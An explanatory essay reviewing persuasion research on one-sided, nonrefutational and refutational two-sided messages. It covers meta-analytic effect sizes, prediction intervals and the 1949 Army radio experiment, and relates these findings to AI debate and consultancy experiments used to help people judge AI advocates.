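# One-sided, two-sided and refutational messages: what persuasion research found and what it predicts for rival AI advocates

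## One-sided, two-sided and refutational messages: the basic distinctions

Someone arguing for a position can leave out the opposing arguments, mention them without answering them, or mention them and try to refute them. Research on message sidedness compares these options. Psychologists have run experiments on them since the 1940s, and researchers in communication and marketing have added many more. The results are now relevant to cases where two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person has to decide between them.

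Take an invented case. A town is considering a roundabout in place of the traffic lights at a junction, and a resident who favours the change writes a leaflet. A one-sided message gives only the arguments for the position it advocates:

> The town should replace the lights at Mill Road with a roundabout. Drivers slow down to enter a roundabout, so crashes there are less severe. They also wouldn't have to wait at a red light when no other car is around.

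A nonrefutational two-sided message mentions opposing arguments or drawbacks but does not answer them. The resident keeps the text above and adds:

> Building the roundabout will close the junction for several weeks, and many cyclists dislike roundabouts. Even so, the town should build it.

A refutational two-sided message mentions the opposing arguments and argues against them:

> Some people object that the works will close the junction for several weeks. But the old lights need replacing anyway, which would close it for nearly as long. Many cyclists dislike roundabouts, but this one will have a separate cycle path around the outside.

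Both of the longer leaflets still ask the reader to support the roundabout. *Using two-sided messages to combat misinformation* (2025) defines a two-sided message in the same way, as one that acknowledges both sides while advocating one. A newspaper report that set out the case for each design and recommended neither would not meet that definition.

The definitions also depend on the leaflet's wording, not its effect. The leaflet is refutational even if a reader finds its reply about the cycle path weak. *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* defends this approach for persuasion research in general. If researchers counted a message as refutational only when readers felt it had successfully answered the objection, they would be building part of the result into the definition.

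### How the experiments work

To compare the leaflets, a researcher recruits several hundred people and randomly assigns each of them one version to read. The groups should then have about the same mix of drivers, cyclists and people who do not care, so the researcher can attribute later differences between them to the leaflets. Afterwards, everyone answers the same questions, which may cover belief (would a roundabout reduce injuries?), attitude (is it a good idea?), intention (would you sign a petition for it?) or the perceived credibility of the author (is this person honest and well informed?). Credibility is somewhat separate from the other measures, since a reader can come to trust the author more without becoming any more favourable to the roundabout.

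Some researchers ask for opinions only once, after the message. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* compares this "post-only" design with one in which people give an opinion, read an argument and give their opinion again. The post-only design prevents an earlier stated opinion from influencing people's answers, but it makes small effects harder to detect.

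More seriously, most experiments use just one message of each kind. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, liken this to testing a claim about men and women by comparing one man with one woman. A result from the Mill Road leaflets might be due entirely to the cycle path. *Testing a model of message sidedness* reports a better design, in which the experimenters compared all three forms and checked the result across 17 messages. The refutational form came first and the nonrefutational form last.

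It is also hard to change sidedness without changing anything else. The refutational leaflet contains two facts that the one-sided leaflet lacks, the worn-out lights and the cycle path, and both are arguments for the roundabout. If it does better, the reason may be that it answered the objections well or just that it offered more arguments. The second explanation is plausible because O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 message design choices and found that giving more evidence had the second-largest average effect.

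### Effect sizes

One experimenter may use a seven-point scale and another a hundred-point scale, so researchers convert each difference into a common unit, often the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. In a sidedness experiment, *r* expresses how much more persuasive one version was than the other. Zero means they were equally persuasive, and the sign shows which was more persuasive.

Rosenthal and Rubin (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, introduced a way to turn *r* into percentages. Suppose that half of the readers got each leaflet, and that half of all the readers ended up persuaded. The better leaflet then persuaded a share of .50 + *r*/2, and the other a share of .50 − *r*/2. For *r* = .08:

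.50 + .08/2 = .54  and  .50 − .08/2 = .46

That is 54 per cent against 46. Many studies report a different unit, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread). Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, give the formula that links the two for groups of equal size:

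*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4),  so  *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

An *r* of .08 converts to a *d* of about 0.16 (.16/√.9936). On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, like IQ, that would be a gap of 2.4 points.

The percentages are a convention based on the assumption that half of the audience is persuaded overall, and critics have complained that lay readers mistake them for real data. If only one reader in ten were persuaded, an *r* of .08 would correspond to about 12.4 per cent against 7.6, a gap of under five points instead of eight.

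People also misread a small *r* as a sign that the messages were weak, a mistake O'Keefe and Hoeken take care to warn against. Suppose that 30 per cent of the town supports the roundabout before any leaflet arrives. Support is then 56 per cent among those who read the one-sided leaflet and 60 per cent among those who read the refutational one. Both leaflets raised support substantially, yet the *r* between them is only about .04. If the two groups had ended at 30 and 34 per cent, *r* would have been much the same, although the one-sided leaflet would have had no effect. To measure a message's absolute effect, the researcher needs a further group that reads no leaflet. Without one, the researcher cannot rule out that both leaflets reduced support and the better-performing one simply reduced it less.

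### Averages, and the spread around them

A meta-analysis is a statistical summary of many experiments on the same question. It is more useful than an ordinary literature review when the individual experiments are too small to detect an effect reliably. The median study behind O'Keefe and Hoeken's review had 161 participants, but an experimenter needs 780 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an *r* of .10, which is typical of message research. With 161 the chance is about one in four, so a reviewer who counted statistically significant results would find that most studies showed no significant difference, even where a real one existed. The meta-analyst instead averages the size of the difference across all the studies, significant or not. *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) explains that meta-analysts can also check whether the average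 is dependable and look for conditions that change the size or direction of the effect.

An average effect can be dependable and still be a poor guide to the next case. Topics, audiences and wordings differ, so the true difference between two kinds of message probably varies from study to study. The 95 per cent confidence interval shows only where the *average* plausibly lies. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins and co-authors, 2009) proposed adding a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study should fall. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* points out that the average and its confidence interval are not an adequate summary when effects vary a lot.

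Across the 58 effects in O'Keefe and Hoeken's data, humorous messages were more persuasive on average than humourless ones (*r* = .119, confidence interval .060 to .178). But the prediction interval runs from −.300 to .500. In the half-and-half percentages, the next humorous message might beat its humourless version by 75 to 25 or lose to it by 65 to 35. Of the 30 prediction intervals in the review, 28 included both positive and negative values, including the one for sidedness. The average effect for sidedness was almost exactly zero, though that figure combines refutational and nonrefutational messages.

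In the definition, "similar" studies are new ones that would have qualified for the meta-analysis, which in this literature means studies with one message and one author. The interval therefore doesn't cover situations with an opponent. It also describes true effects, so the observed result of a small experiment can easily fall outside it by chance.

Researchers look for conditions that would explain the variation in effects. One of the main candidates is elaboration, or how much a person thinks about the content of a message. A resident who drives through Mill Road every day may weigh each argument, remember the last roadworks and think of objections that the leaflet never mentions. Someone passing through may skim it and judge it by whether the author sounds like an engineer. Elaboration is a matter of degree, and it depends on both motivation, such as whether the issue affects the reader,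 and ability, such as whether the reader has the time and background to follow the message. On present evidence, it is doubtful that such conditions will explain the variation. When O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at effects under one specified condition, such as a particular type of audience or content, 90 of the 93 prediction intervals still included both positive and negative effects.

### One author, an early speaker, and two advocates

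The leaflets have a single author, and the reader hears from nobody else. Conclusions about them may not apply when the reader hears from more than one source.

Suppose the resident speaks at a meeting on Monday and an opponent of the roundabout speaks on Thursday. On Monday the resident can raise the opponent's arguments and refute them, and the speech may read exactly like the refutational leaflet. But on Thursday the audience will hear those arguments again, at full strength, from someone who believes them. The resident's speech now succeeds if Monday's listeners still favour the roundabout on Friday.

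Or suppose that the council invites both residents to the same meeting and each defends a side. The audience will hear the arguments for and against the roundabout even if each speech is strictly one-sided.

The arrangements differ mainly in who controls the objections. The leaflet's writer chose the objections about roadworks and cyclists, and phrased both mildly. An opponent might have started with the cost, which the writer left out. So a finding that refutational leaflets persuade better than one-sided ones may or may not hold for an advocate who faces a live opponent, and only experiments with two advocates can settle that.

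In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who then chooses an answer. Irving and colleagues proposed the procedure in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. It rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The rules vary between studies. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words and had both write at the same time, so that neither could reply to the other within a round. In Michael and colleagues' version, the judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate.

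Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single AI advocate, the consultant. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer to argue for half of the time and the wrong answer the other half. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's word allowance so that a judge saw as much argument per round as in a debate. Consultancy resembles the leaflet in having one author, but it differs in letting the judge ask questions.

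### Persuasion and accuracy

Experiments on leaflets usually measure how far readers move toward the advocated position, whatever it is. Experiments on AI debate usually measure whether the judge ends up with the right answer, which requires a question that has one. "Did injuries fall at the last three junctions that the town converted?" has a right answer, but "Is the roundabout a good idea?" may not.

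An advocate can persuade many judges without changing their average accuracy. Suppose 100 judges face a question with two possible answers, and 50 of them start out right. A consultant wins over 40 per cent of those who disagree with it and loses none of those who agree. That leaves 70 judges right when it argues for the right answer and 30 when it argues for the wrong one. The consultant moves 20 judges each time, but if it argues for each answer equally often, average accuracy stays at 50 per cent. In general, if an advocate shifts *m*₁ percentage points of judges to its side when it is right and *m*₂ when it is wrong, an even mixture of the two changes accuracy by (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/2 points. A more persuasive advocate therefore improves accuracy only if its extra skill works better for true answers than for false ones.

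Michael and colleagues built both outcomes into a single game. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally assigned to the right answer, less a small penalty for each extra round. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to that debater's answer, right or wrong. If the judge finished 80 per cent sure of the wrong answer, the debater arguing for it scored −0.32, close to the maximum of zero, while the judge scored −2.32 before any penalty.

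Arguing well is different from persuading people and from being right. O'Keefe (2006), in *Normatively Responsible Advocacy*, separates the study of what persuades from the study of what makes an argument sound. He counts refuting counterarguments among the sound practices that also commonly persuade. But the resident could answer every objection fairly and still be wrong about the roundabout.

Measuring accuracy only at the end is not quite enough either, because some judges already knew the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, compared each judge's first and last answers and counted moves from false to true separately from moves from true to false. Carro and colleagues made a similar comparison and arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. If a debate moved ten judges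 from false to true and ten from true to false, this design would record twenty changes of mind and no net gain in accuracy.

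## What the meta-analyses found about persuasiveness

On average, a refutational two-sided message persuades slightly better than a one-sided message, and a nonrefutational two-sided message persuades slightly worse. The main meta-analyses all found this order. They measured persuasion, not whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. The average differences are small and the results behind them vary a great deal, which makes the findings hard for speakers to apply.

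### Two kinds of message under one name

Mike Allen, a communication researcher, combined 26 studies with 7,547 participants in his 1991 *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*. Overall, two-sided messages had a tiny advantage (*r* = .041, equivalent to persuading about 52 per cent of readers rather than 48 if half of all readers are persuaded). But the results varied more than chance would explain, which suggested that the studies were not all measuring the same thing.

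Some of the studies tested refutational messages and others tested nonrefutational ones. In the 19 studies of refutational messages, the average effect was .076 in favour of the two-sided version. In the six studies of nonrefutational messages, it was −.060, which favoured the one-sided version. Most of the unexplained variation disappeared once Allen separated the two kinds.

To judge whether there was any variation to explain, Allen used a rule of thumb called the 75 per cent rule. Suppose that sidedness had exactly the same true effect in every study. The observed correlations would still differ, because each researcher recruits different people. This is sampling error, and a standard formula gives the variance it should produce:

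expected variance = (1 − *r*²)² / (*n* − 1)

Here *r* is the average correlation and *n* is the number of participants in a study. Allen's studies averaged about 290 participants each, so the variance expected from sampling error is about .00345, a standard deviation of .059. If sampling error accounts for at least 75 per cent of the variance observed among the results, the reviewer treats the studies as homogeneous, meaning that a single underlying effect could have produced them all. The other 25 per cent allows for problems such as unreliable questionnaires and coding mistakes. Studies of this size would therefore count as homogeneous if their observed variance was no more than .0046 (.00345/.75).

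A short calculation shows why the split helped so much. Treat the studies as equal in size, and suppose that every refutational message had a true effect of exactly .076 and every nonrefutational message exactly −.060. The two groups are then .136 apart, and they make up 76 and 24 per cent of the 25 studies. Mixing them adds this much to the variance:

.76 × .24 × .136² ≈ .0034

That is about as much as sampling error produces, so sampling error would account for only half of the total. The combined set would fail the rule even though the effects within each group were uniform. Separating the groups removes the extra .0034.

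However, the rule uses a proportion, which cannot show how much effects vary in absolute terms, as O'Keefe and Hoeken point out about similar measures. When studies are small, sampling error is large, so the remaining 25 per cent can include a lot of real variation. With 290 people per study, a set of studies can pass the rule while the true effects have a standard deviation of about .034. With 50 people per study, that standard deviation can be about .08, as large as the average advantage of refutation. Six nonrefutational studies are also too few for a reliable estimate of spread. O'Keefe and Hoeken left out every meta-analysis with fewer than ten effects for much the same reason.

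### Testing all three forms together

None of the studies in Allen's review compared all three forms. The gap of .136 between refutational and nonrefutational messages comes from subtracting the results of one set of experiments from those of another, and the two sets had different topics and audiences. If the drawbacks mentioned in the nonrefutational messages happened to be more damaging, that would explain part of the gap.

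Allen and nine colleagues had run the missing comparison a year earlier, in *Testing a model of message sidedness*. They used new data to try to replicate a ranking of the three forms from a 1987 meta-analysis by Jackson and Allen. They found the same ranking, with the one-sided message in the middle.

The 1990 study provides evidence that another meta-analysis could not. A reviewer who searches finished studies for a dividing line may find one that fits by chance, but the 1990 team had the ranking before they collected their data, so the data could have contradicted it. Random assignment to all three message forms also addressed the concern about different topics and audiences.

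The team's use of 17 messages was relevant to a dispute about method at the time. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* compares two strategies. In the first, each researcher tests a single message, and a later meta-analysis combines the results. In the second, a researcher puts many messages into one experiment and treats them as a random sample of the messages that someone could have written, so the statistical test covers new messages as well as new readers. The article favours the second strategy as more dependable and efficient.

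The 1990 team describe the effects as consistent across the 17 messages, which makes it unlikely that one peculiar message produced the ranking. This consistency is weaker evidence that the advantage was the same size for every message, because a test for differences between messages can easily miss them if too few people read each one.

### The larger review, and an average of zero

O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis was about four times the size of Allen's, with 107 studies and 20,111 participants. *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* gives its main results. Across 42 studies, refutational two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones (*r* = .08). Across 65 studies, nonrefutational two-sided messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones (*r* = −.05), a difference O'Keefe calls dependable. If half of all readers are persuaded overall, that difference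 means nonrefutational messages persuade 47.5 per cent of their readers and one-sided messages persuade 52.5 per cent.

These averages are almost the same as Allen's. O'Keefe presumably included many of the studies that Allen had found, so the two reviews are not independent. But O'Keefe had more than ten times as many nonrefutational studies, and their average barely changed. The 107 studies also include consumer advertisements, for which admitting a drawback has somewhat different effects.

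In 2021, O'Keefe and Hoeken combined the same 107 effects without separating the two kinds. The average effect was −.002, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.035 to .030.

| Review | Two-sided messages compared with one-sided | Studies | Average *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, 1991 | All | 26 | .041 |
| | Refutational | 19 | .076 |
| | Nonrefutational | 6 | −.060 |
| O'Keefe, 1999 | Refutational | 42 | .08 |
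| | Nonrefutational | 65 | −.05 |
| O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021 | All | 107 | −.002 |

It would be easy to read the last row as a correction of the rows above it. But the zero follows from O'Keefe's own figures. Weight his two averages by the number of studies and they cancel almost exactly:

(42 × .08 + 65 × −.05) / 107 ≈ .001

The combined average therefore depends heavily on how many experiments tested each kind of message. If researchers had run 65 refutational experiments and 42 nonrefutational ones, with the same average effect for each kind, the overall figure would have been about .03. Allen's overall average was positive because three quarters of his studies used refutational messages, compared with two fifths of O'Keefe's.

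O'Keefe and Hoeken reused the effects from 1999 without adjusting or recomputing them, so their reanalysis adds information about the spread of those effects, but its average is not a new test of whether refutation helps. When they analysed the nonrefutational messages separately, the average effect was still negative and statistically significant.

### What a speaker can expect next time

For two-sided messages as a whole, the 95 per cent prediction interval runs from −.277 to .273. If half the audience were persuaded overall, the next two-sided message might persuade 64 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for its one-sided version, or it might do worse by about the same margin.

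Part of this spread comes from mixing messages that tend to help with messages that tend to hurt. To see how much, start with the approximate formula for the interval:

prediction interval = average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

The standard error (SE) measures the uncertainty about the average, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. The multiplier *t* is about 1.98 for 107 studies. The published intervals imply an SE of about .017 and a τ of about .14, so nearly all of the prediction interval's width reflects real differences between studies. Ten times as many studies would narrow the confidence interval to about a third of its width but would barely narrow the prediction interval.

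O'Keefe's two averages are .13 apart, and the groups make up 39 and 61 per cent of the studies. Mixing them adds a variance of about .004, by the same calculation as for Allen's data. The total variance of the true effects (τ²) is about .019, so the distinction between refutational and nonrefutational messages accounts for roughly a fifth of it. If the remaining variation is about equal in the two groups, the true effects within each group have a standard deviation of about .12. The effect of a new refutational message should then fall roughly between −.16 and .32, and that of a new nonrefutational message between −.29 and .19.

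These ranges are estimates from the published totals, not intervals that O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated, and the assumption of equal spread may be wrong. But they fit the wider pattern in the 2021 review. O'Keefe and Hoeken also reported 214 prediction intervals for effects under combinations of two conditions, such as one type of message with one type of audience. Of these, 211 included both positive and negative values. Sidedness accounted for 28 of the 214, so even the direction of the effect was uncertain for at least 25 of the 28 sidedness combinations.

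The resident who wants a roundabout at Mill Road has to choose between the one-sided and the refutational leaflet. If true effects follow a bell curve with the values above, a refutational version will do better than a one-sided version about three times in four, and a nonrefutational version will do worse about two times in three. Those are decent odds for the refutational leaflet, but the resident can't tell from the average of 42 studies whether this particular leaflet will be among the quarter that do worse than their one-sided versions, for example because the objection is more memorable than the reply.

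The average advantage from refuting objections can be nearly worthless as a forecast for one leaflet, but it is a reliable guide for an organisation that writes a hundred leaflets on a hundred topics. The organisation's gains and losses would largely cancel out, and its average advantage would very probably lie between .05 and .11. O'Keefe and Hoeken similarly suggest that message designers choose the form with the better average "because you should play the odds", though they expect that choice to be wrong sometimes.

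The resident could also test both versions on a sample of people before printing. An experimenter needs about 1,220 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an *r* of .08, while the studies in O'Keefe's review had an average of 188. A campaign about to write to a whole country could afford such a test, and a difference of a few percentage points might matter there, as in O'Keefe and Hoeken's example of close elections. For a junction in one town, it would be cheaper to refute the objections without testing.

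Even .08 may be too high. If researchers were less likely to publish experiments that found little difference, the available studies overstate the effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken raise this possibility for all 30 design choices they reviewed, but they don't estimate the size of the overstatement.

### The popular version

O'Keefe's 107 studies, with 20,111 participants, do not show that two-sided messages as a group are more persuasive than one-sided ones. The result depends mostly on how the message presents the opposing view, and 65 of the studies tested the form of two-sided message that did worse on average. Even so, the literature is usually summarised as showing that two-sided messages are more persuasive. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a popular article, cites O'Keefe's studies for the claim that two-sided arguments beat one-sided ones across different types of message and audience,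 though it adds "one big proviso" about how to present the opposing view.

"Balanced" is also a poor description of the refutational message, the form that did better, because it gives the reader more reasons to accept the advocated position than a one-sided message does. The nonrefutational message is closer to balanced, since it leaves the drawbacks unanswered. A speaker who took the headline literally might add concessions to a speech without answering them and end up slightly less persuasive.

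Advocates may still have good reason to concede drawbacks, since listeners may need to know about them. But O'Keefe gives unanswered concessions little credit even as good argument, because he thinks advocates have a duty to defend their position against objections and that merely mentioning the objections doesn't fulfill it. Overall, the evidence indicates that answering objections usually helps persuasion a little, while raising them without answering them usually hurts it a little.

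### Evidence since 1999

The literature has advanced less than one might expect. O'Keefe and Hoeken searched for meta-analyses up to November 2019 and, where several covered the same design choice, used the one with the most effects that met their criteria. For sidedness, that was O'Keefe's review, then 20 years old. They excluded a 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising because it counted several effects from the same participants.

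Some later meta-analyses look relevant but answer a different question. *Debunking*, by Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), combined 52 effects from 6,878 people and found that debunking misinformation had an effect of *d* = 1.14 to 1.33. That converts to an *r* of roughly .50 to .55, more than six times the average advantage of refutational messages. O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded this meta-analysis because it compares a message with no message at all. The sidedness averages compare two messages, so the larger figure doesn't show that refutation is more powerful than the sidedness research suggests.

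Recent research on vaccines mostly concerns how a message might work. Ellwood (2021), in *Study suggests persuasive messaging can help counter vaccine misinformation by mitigating anger*, describes a study in which refutational messages made attitudes toward vaccines more favourable by reducing anger. *Re-Routing Persuasion* (2024) examined two-sided conversion messages, in which a speaker who used to hold the opposing view explains their change of mind. These messages reduced resistance indirectly, and the pattern differed between people with high and low vaccine hesitancy.

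Indirect effects like these are easy to mistake for proof that the message persuades better overall. The total effect of a message is the sum of its indirect effect and everything else it does:

total effect = indirect effect + direct effect

Suppose a refutational message reduces anger, and this raises average support for a vaccine by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. If the message also introduces some readers to a rumour they had never heard, and this lowers average support by 0.2 points, readers as a group are no more favourable than before, even though the message did reduce anger. It is also hard to tell whether reduced anger increased support, because experimenters usually assign the message at random but not the anger. People who became less angry may have been more receptive to begin with.

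The most direct recent comparison, *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), found that two-sided texts did no better overall than a one-sided text at changing what people said they believed. It reports three experiments with a total of 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. The two-sided texts described individual studies in favour of homeopathy and also gave the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. The third experiment added a one-sided text that contained only the consensus.

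This result doesn't fit neatly into either category. The consensus text told readers that homeopathy fails once one considers all the evidence. That is a reply of sorts to the favourable studies, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with them, as a full refutation would. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the .08 for refutational messages. It is also too small to settle the matter. The third experiment had about 516 participants, spread over several versions. Even with all of them split between two versions, it would have detected a true effect of .08 less than half the time.

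Other researchers have studied openness to opposing views. In a series of experiments by Xu and Petty, which the homeopathy paper reviews, two-sided messages that acknowledged the reader's own position made people with strong attitudes say they were more open to opposing views, but their attitudes did not change more than after one-sided messages. The overview *Using two-sided messages to combat misinformation* also lists openness to correction among the potential benefits. Openness may well be a step toward persuasion, but it is not itself a shift toward the advocated position, so these results do not change the meta-analytic averages.

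## Why refuting helps, and for which audiences

In early 1945 the US Army had reports that overconfidence was hurting morale, so it wanted its soldiers to expect a long war with Japan. The people who produced its orientation programmes often disagreed about whether to mention the arguments that the war would be short. Some thought this would only raise doubts. Others thought soldiers who expected a quick victory would be thinking of those arguments anyway, and would resent a speaker who left them out.

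Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested one-sided and two-sided messages for the War Department and published the results in 1949. Their work is the source of the idea that the right form of message depends on the audience, especially on whether people already agree and how much schooling they have had. Schramm (1960) reprinted their account in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

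### The Army radio experiment

The researchers recorded two radio talks in which a commentator argued that the war would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The 15-minute one-sided talk covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the size of its army and the determination of its people. The other talk included all of this and four more minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. The commentator argued that the war would be long despite these advantages, without rebutting them one by one. The Mill Road leaflet has a similar structure, with the roadworks conceded before an "even so".

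In each of eight training companies, one platoon heard the one-sided talk, another heard the longer talk and a third heard neither. The men had filled in an anonymous survey the week before, and straight after the talk they answered some of the same questions in what looked like a questionnaire about the programme. The researchers matched the two sets of answers by details such as date of birth. That left 625 men, 214 for each talk and 197 in the control group.

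The main question asked how long the war would last after victory in Europe. The researchers took the percentage of men who raised their estimate by at least half a year, subtracted the percentage who lowered it by that much, and then subtracted the same figure for the control group. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Men | One-sided talk | Talk with both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a short war (under two years) | 36 | 48 |
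| Expected a long war | 52 | 23 |
| Had not finished high school | 46 | 31 |
| Had finished high school | 35 | 49 |

About three quarters of the men expected a short war, so the overall effects were nearly equal:

one-sided: .75 × 36 + .25 × 52 = 40
both sides: .75 × 48 + .25 × 23 ≈ 42

The natural reading is that the longer talk worked better on opponents and on educated men, and worse on everyone else. But Hovland and colleagues also divided the men by opinion and schooling together, and then the pattern looks different:

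| Schooling | Expected | One-sided talk | Talk with both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not finished high school | Short war | 44 | 51 |
| Had not finished high school | Long war | 64 | −3 |
| Had finished high school | Short war | 30 | 44 |
| Had finished high school | Long war | 39 | 54 |

The two-sided talk did better in three of the four groups. The case for giving supporters only one side rests entirely on the fourth, the less educated men who already expected a long war. If about half of the men who expected a long war were less educated, only about 27 men in this group heard each talk.

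Hovland and colleagues warned that the figures for these small groups were unstable, but calculated odds of less than one in 100 that chance would produce a gap of 67 points. That calculation treated each man as an independent case. But the researchers had assigned whole platoons, eight to each talk, and the men in a platoon shared a meeting and probably many opinions. The true odds of a chance result are therefore likely to be higher.

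The scoring is a further problem for this group. A man who lowered his estimate from three years to two after the talk still agreed with the commentator, who had said "at least two", but he was counted as having moved the wrong way. Some of the apparent failure among supporters may therefore be men who settled on the commentator's own number.

The commentator was also wrong, since Japan surrendered a little over three months after victory in Europe. The men who were persuaded by either talk to raise their estimates generally ended up further from the truth. Hovland and colleagues had picked the topic partly because most military experts thought the evidence favoured a long war.

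#### The missing argument about Russia

Neither talk mentioned that Russia might join the war against Japan, because the Army could not take a position on that. The omission mattered more than the researchers had expected, because the Russians had announced less than a week earlier that they would not renew their pact with Japan. When asked what important facts the programme had left out, 23 per cent of the men who heard both sides mentioned Russian help, compared with 13 per cent of those who heard the one-sided talk.

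Among men who expected a short war and were counting on a great deal of Russian help, 53 per cent thought the one-sided talk did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 37 per cent for the two-sided talk. Among those who expected a short war but were not counting on Russia, the two-sided talk did slightly better, by 61 per cent to 56. Hovland and colleagues concluded that a speaker who appears to cover both sides has to cover every important objection, or the attempt may "boomerang".

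The opinion data hardly support this warning, though it is a sensible one. The two-sided talk still moved more of the men who were counting on Russia than the one-sided talk did (43 points against 36). That 7-point advantage was smaller than its 16-point advantage among the other optimists, but with only 66 to 86 men in each group, the difference between the two advantages is smaller than its standard error. The evidence that the omission made the talk seem less complete seems clearer than the evidence that it weakened the talk's effect on opinion.

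### What became of the audience differences

In *Argumentative Message Structure and Prior Familiarity as Predictors of Source Credibility* (1967), Weston referred to the advice to present both sides to audiences who disagree as the traditional proposition, but described the studies behind it as inconclusive and often contradictory. The later meta-analyses gave the advice little support.

If we treat the 1949 net percentages as ordinary percentages, the two-sided talk had an effect of about *r* = .12 among men who disagreed with the commentator and −.30 among men who agreed. In Allen's 1991 meta-analysis, the average effect of two-sided messages was .082 with unfavourable audiences and .002 with favourable ones. Two-sided messages therefore still had an advantage with opponents, though a smaller one, and no longer had a disadvantage with supporters.

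Even the remaining gap is hard to interpret. Both of Allen's audience groups were heterogeneous, so sorting studies by audience did not make the results as consistent as sorting them by refutation had. The gap might also reflect the type of message. Given Allen's averages for refutational and nonrefutational messages (.076 and −.060), a set of studies in which 46 per cent of the messages were refutational would average about .002, and a set with only refutational messages would come very close to .082. Because the review included only six nonrefutational studies, the gap could arise if most of them had used favourable audiences. There is no evidence that this happened, but the averages don't rule it out.

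In his larger 1999 review, O'Keefe found that neither the audience's initial position nor its education made much difference. A speaker who knows only that the audience is hostile, or only that it is well educated, therefore has little reason to change the form of the message.

### Three explanations

The ranking of the three forms still needs explaining. Why should answering objections help at all, when it means repeating them?

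According to the discounting hypothesis, a speaker who presents one side of an issue as if there were no other loses credibility with listeners who know the issue is controversial. They conclude that the speaker is either ignorant or hiding something, and give the speaker's arguments less weight. A speaker who brings up the other side avoids this penalty. Hovland and colleagues made a similar point when they suggested that soldiers would find the longer talk more impartial.

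Refutational messages might beat one-sided ones because they show that the speaker knows about the objections and is candid about them. But nonrefutational messages, which mention objections without answering them, also show this knowledge and are arguably more candid, so they should beat one-sided messages too. On average they do slightly worse. The explanation therefore works only if each objection also gives the listener a reason to disagree, and this usually reduces persuasion more than candour increases it. The reduction should be smallest when the listener already knows the objection.

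Another explanation is that listeners' own objections make them resist a message, and refutation answers those objections. A resident of Mill Road who is worried about cyclists will raise that worry against any leaflet, whether or not the leaflet mentions it. A one-sided leaflet leaves the worry unanswered, a nonrefutational one reminds the resident of it without answering it, and a refutational one supplies a reply. This explanation predicts the ranking in the meta-analyses without extra assumptions. It also implies that a weak reply could be worse than none, since it reminds the reader of the objection and is easy to reject.

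The results from the soldiers fit this explanation less well. The two-sided talk offered no specific replies to the American advantages, yet it worked better on the men who were presumably relying on them. Perhaps "even taking our advantages into account" was a sufficient reply, or perhaps those men thought the speaker was being fair, which would support the discounting explanation.

The third explanation is elaboration. People who disagree with a message may examine it more closely than people who agree, and close examination should make good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so. If a refutational message contains better arguments than a one-sided message, its advantage should be greatest with a hostile audience. Allen's averages of .082 and .002 fit this prediction, but O'Keefe found no substantial difference by initial position.

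Allen complained that the elaboration account can be adjusted to fit any result. If a message persuades hostile readers, a researcher can say they thought hard about strong arguments, and if it doesn't, that the arguments were weak or the readers didn't think much about them. Testing the account requires measuring the strength of the arguments beforehand, for example by having other people rate them, and checking how much each audience thought about the message. An experiment that records only initial opinion and final attitude can't test it.

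### Does the audience already know the other side?

Agreement and schooling are both rough guides to whether the listener already knows that there is another side and what its arguments are. Hovland and colleagues suggested that the talk with both sides was especially likely to backfire on less educated supporters who had never come across the American advantages before. A few researchers later tested this idea directly.

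In *Persuasiveness of One- and Two-Sided Communications as a Function of Awareness There Are Two Sides* (1970), Jones and Brehm found that a one-sided message was less persuasive when people knew that the issue had two sides. This result helps tell the explanations apart, because a person can know that a dispute exists without knowing any of the arguments. Such a person has no particular objection for the speaker to answer, but has reason to distrust a speaker who ignores the dispute. Chu's *Prior Familiarity, Perceived Bias, and One-Sided versus Two-Sided Communications* (1967) examined this distrust directly and found that people familiar with the opposing arguments saw a one-sided message as more biased, as the discounting hypothesis predicts.

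Hass and Linder (1972), in *Counterargument availability and the effects of message structure on persuasion*, reported three experiments. In the first, 84 undergraduates knew in advance that they would hear a persuasive message. The researchers expected the message to be more persuasive if it acknowledged the counterarguments early, but it was significantly less so. Another experiment, with 134 people, produced the same reversal, which the researchers traced to the passage meant to acknowledge the counterarguments. They later concluded that this passage was really an inadequate refutation, which had probably increased people's resistance.

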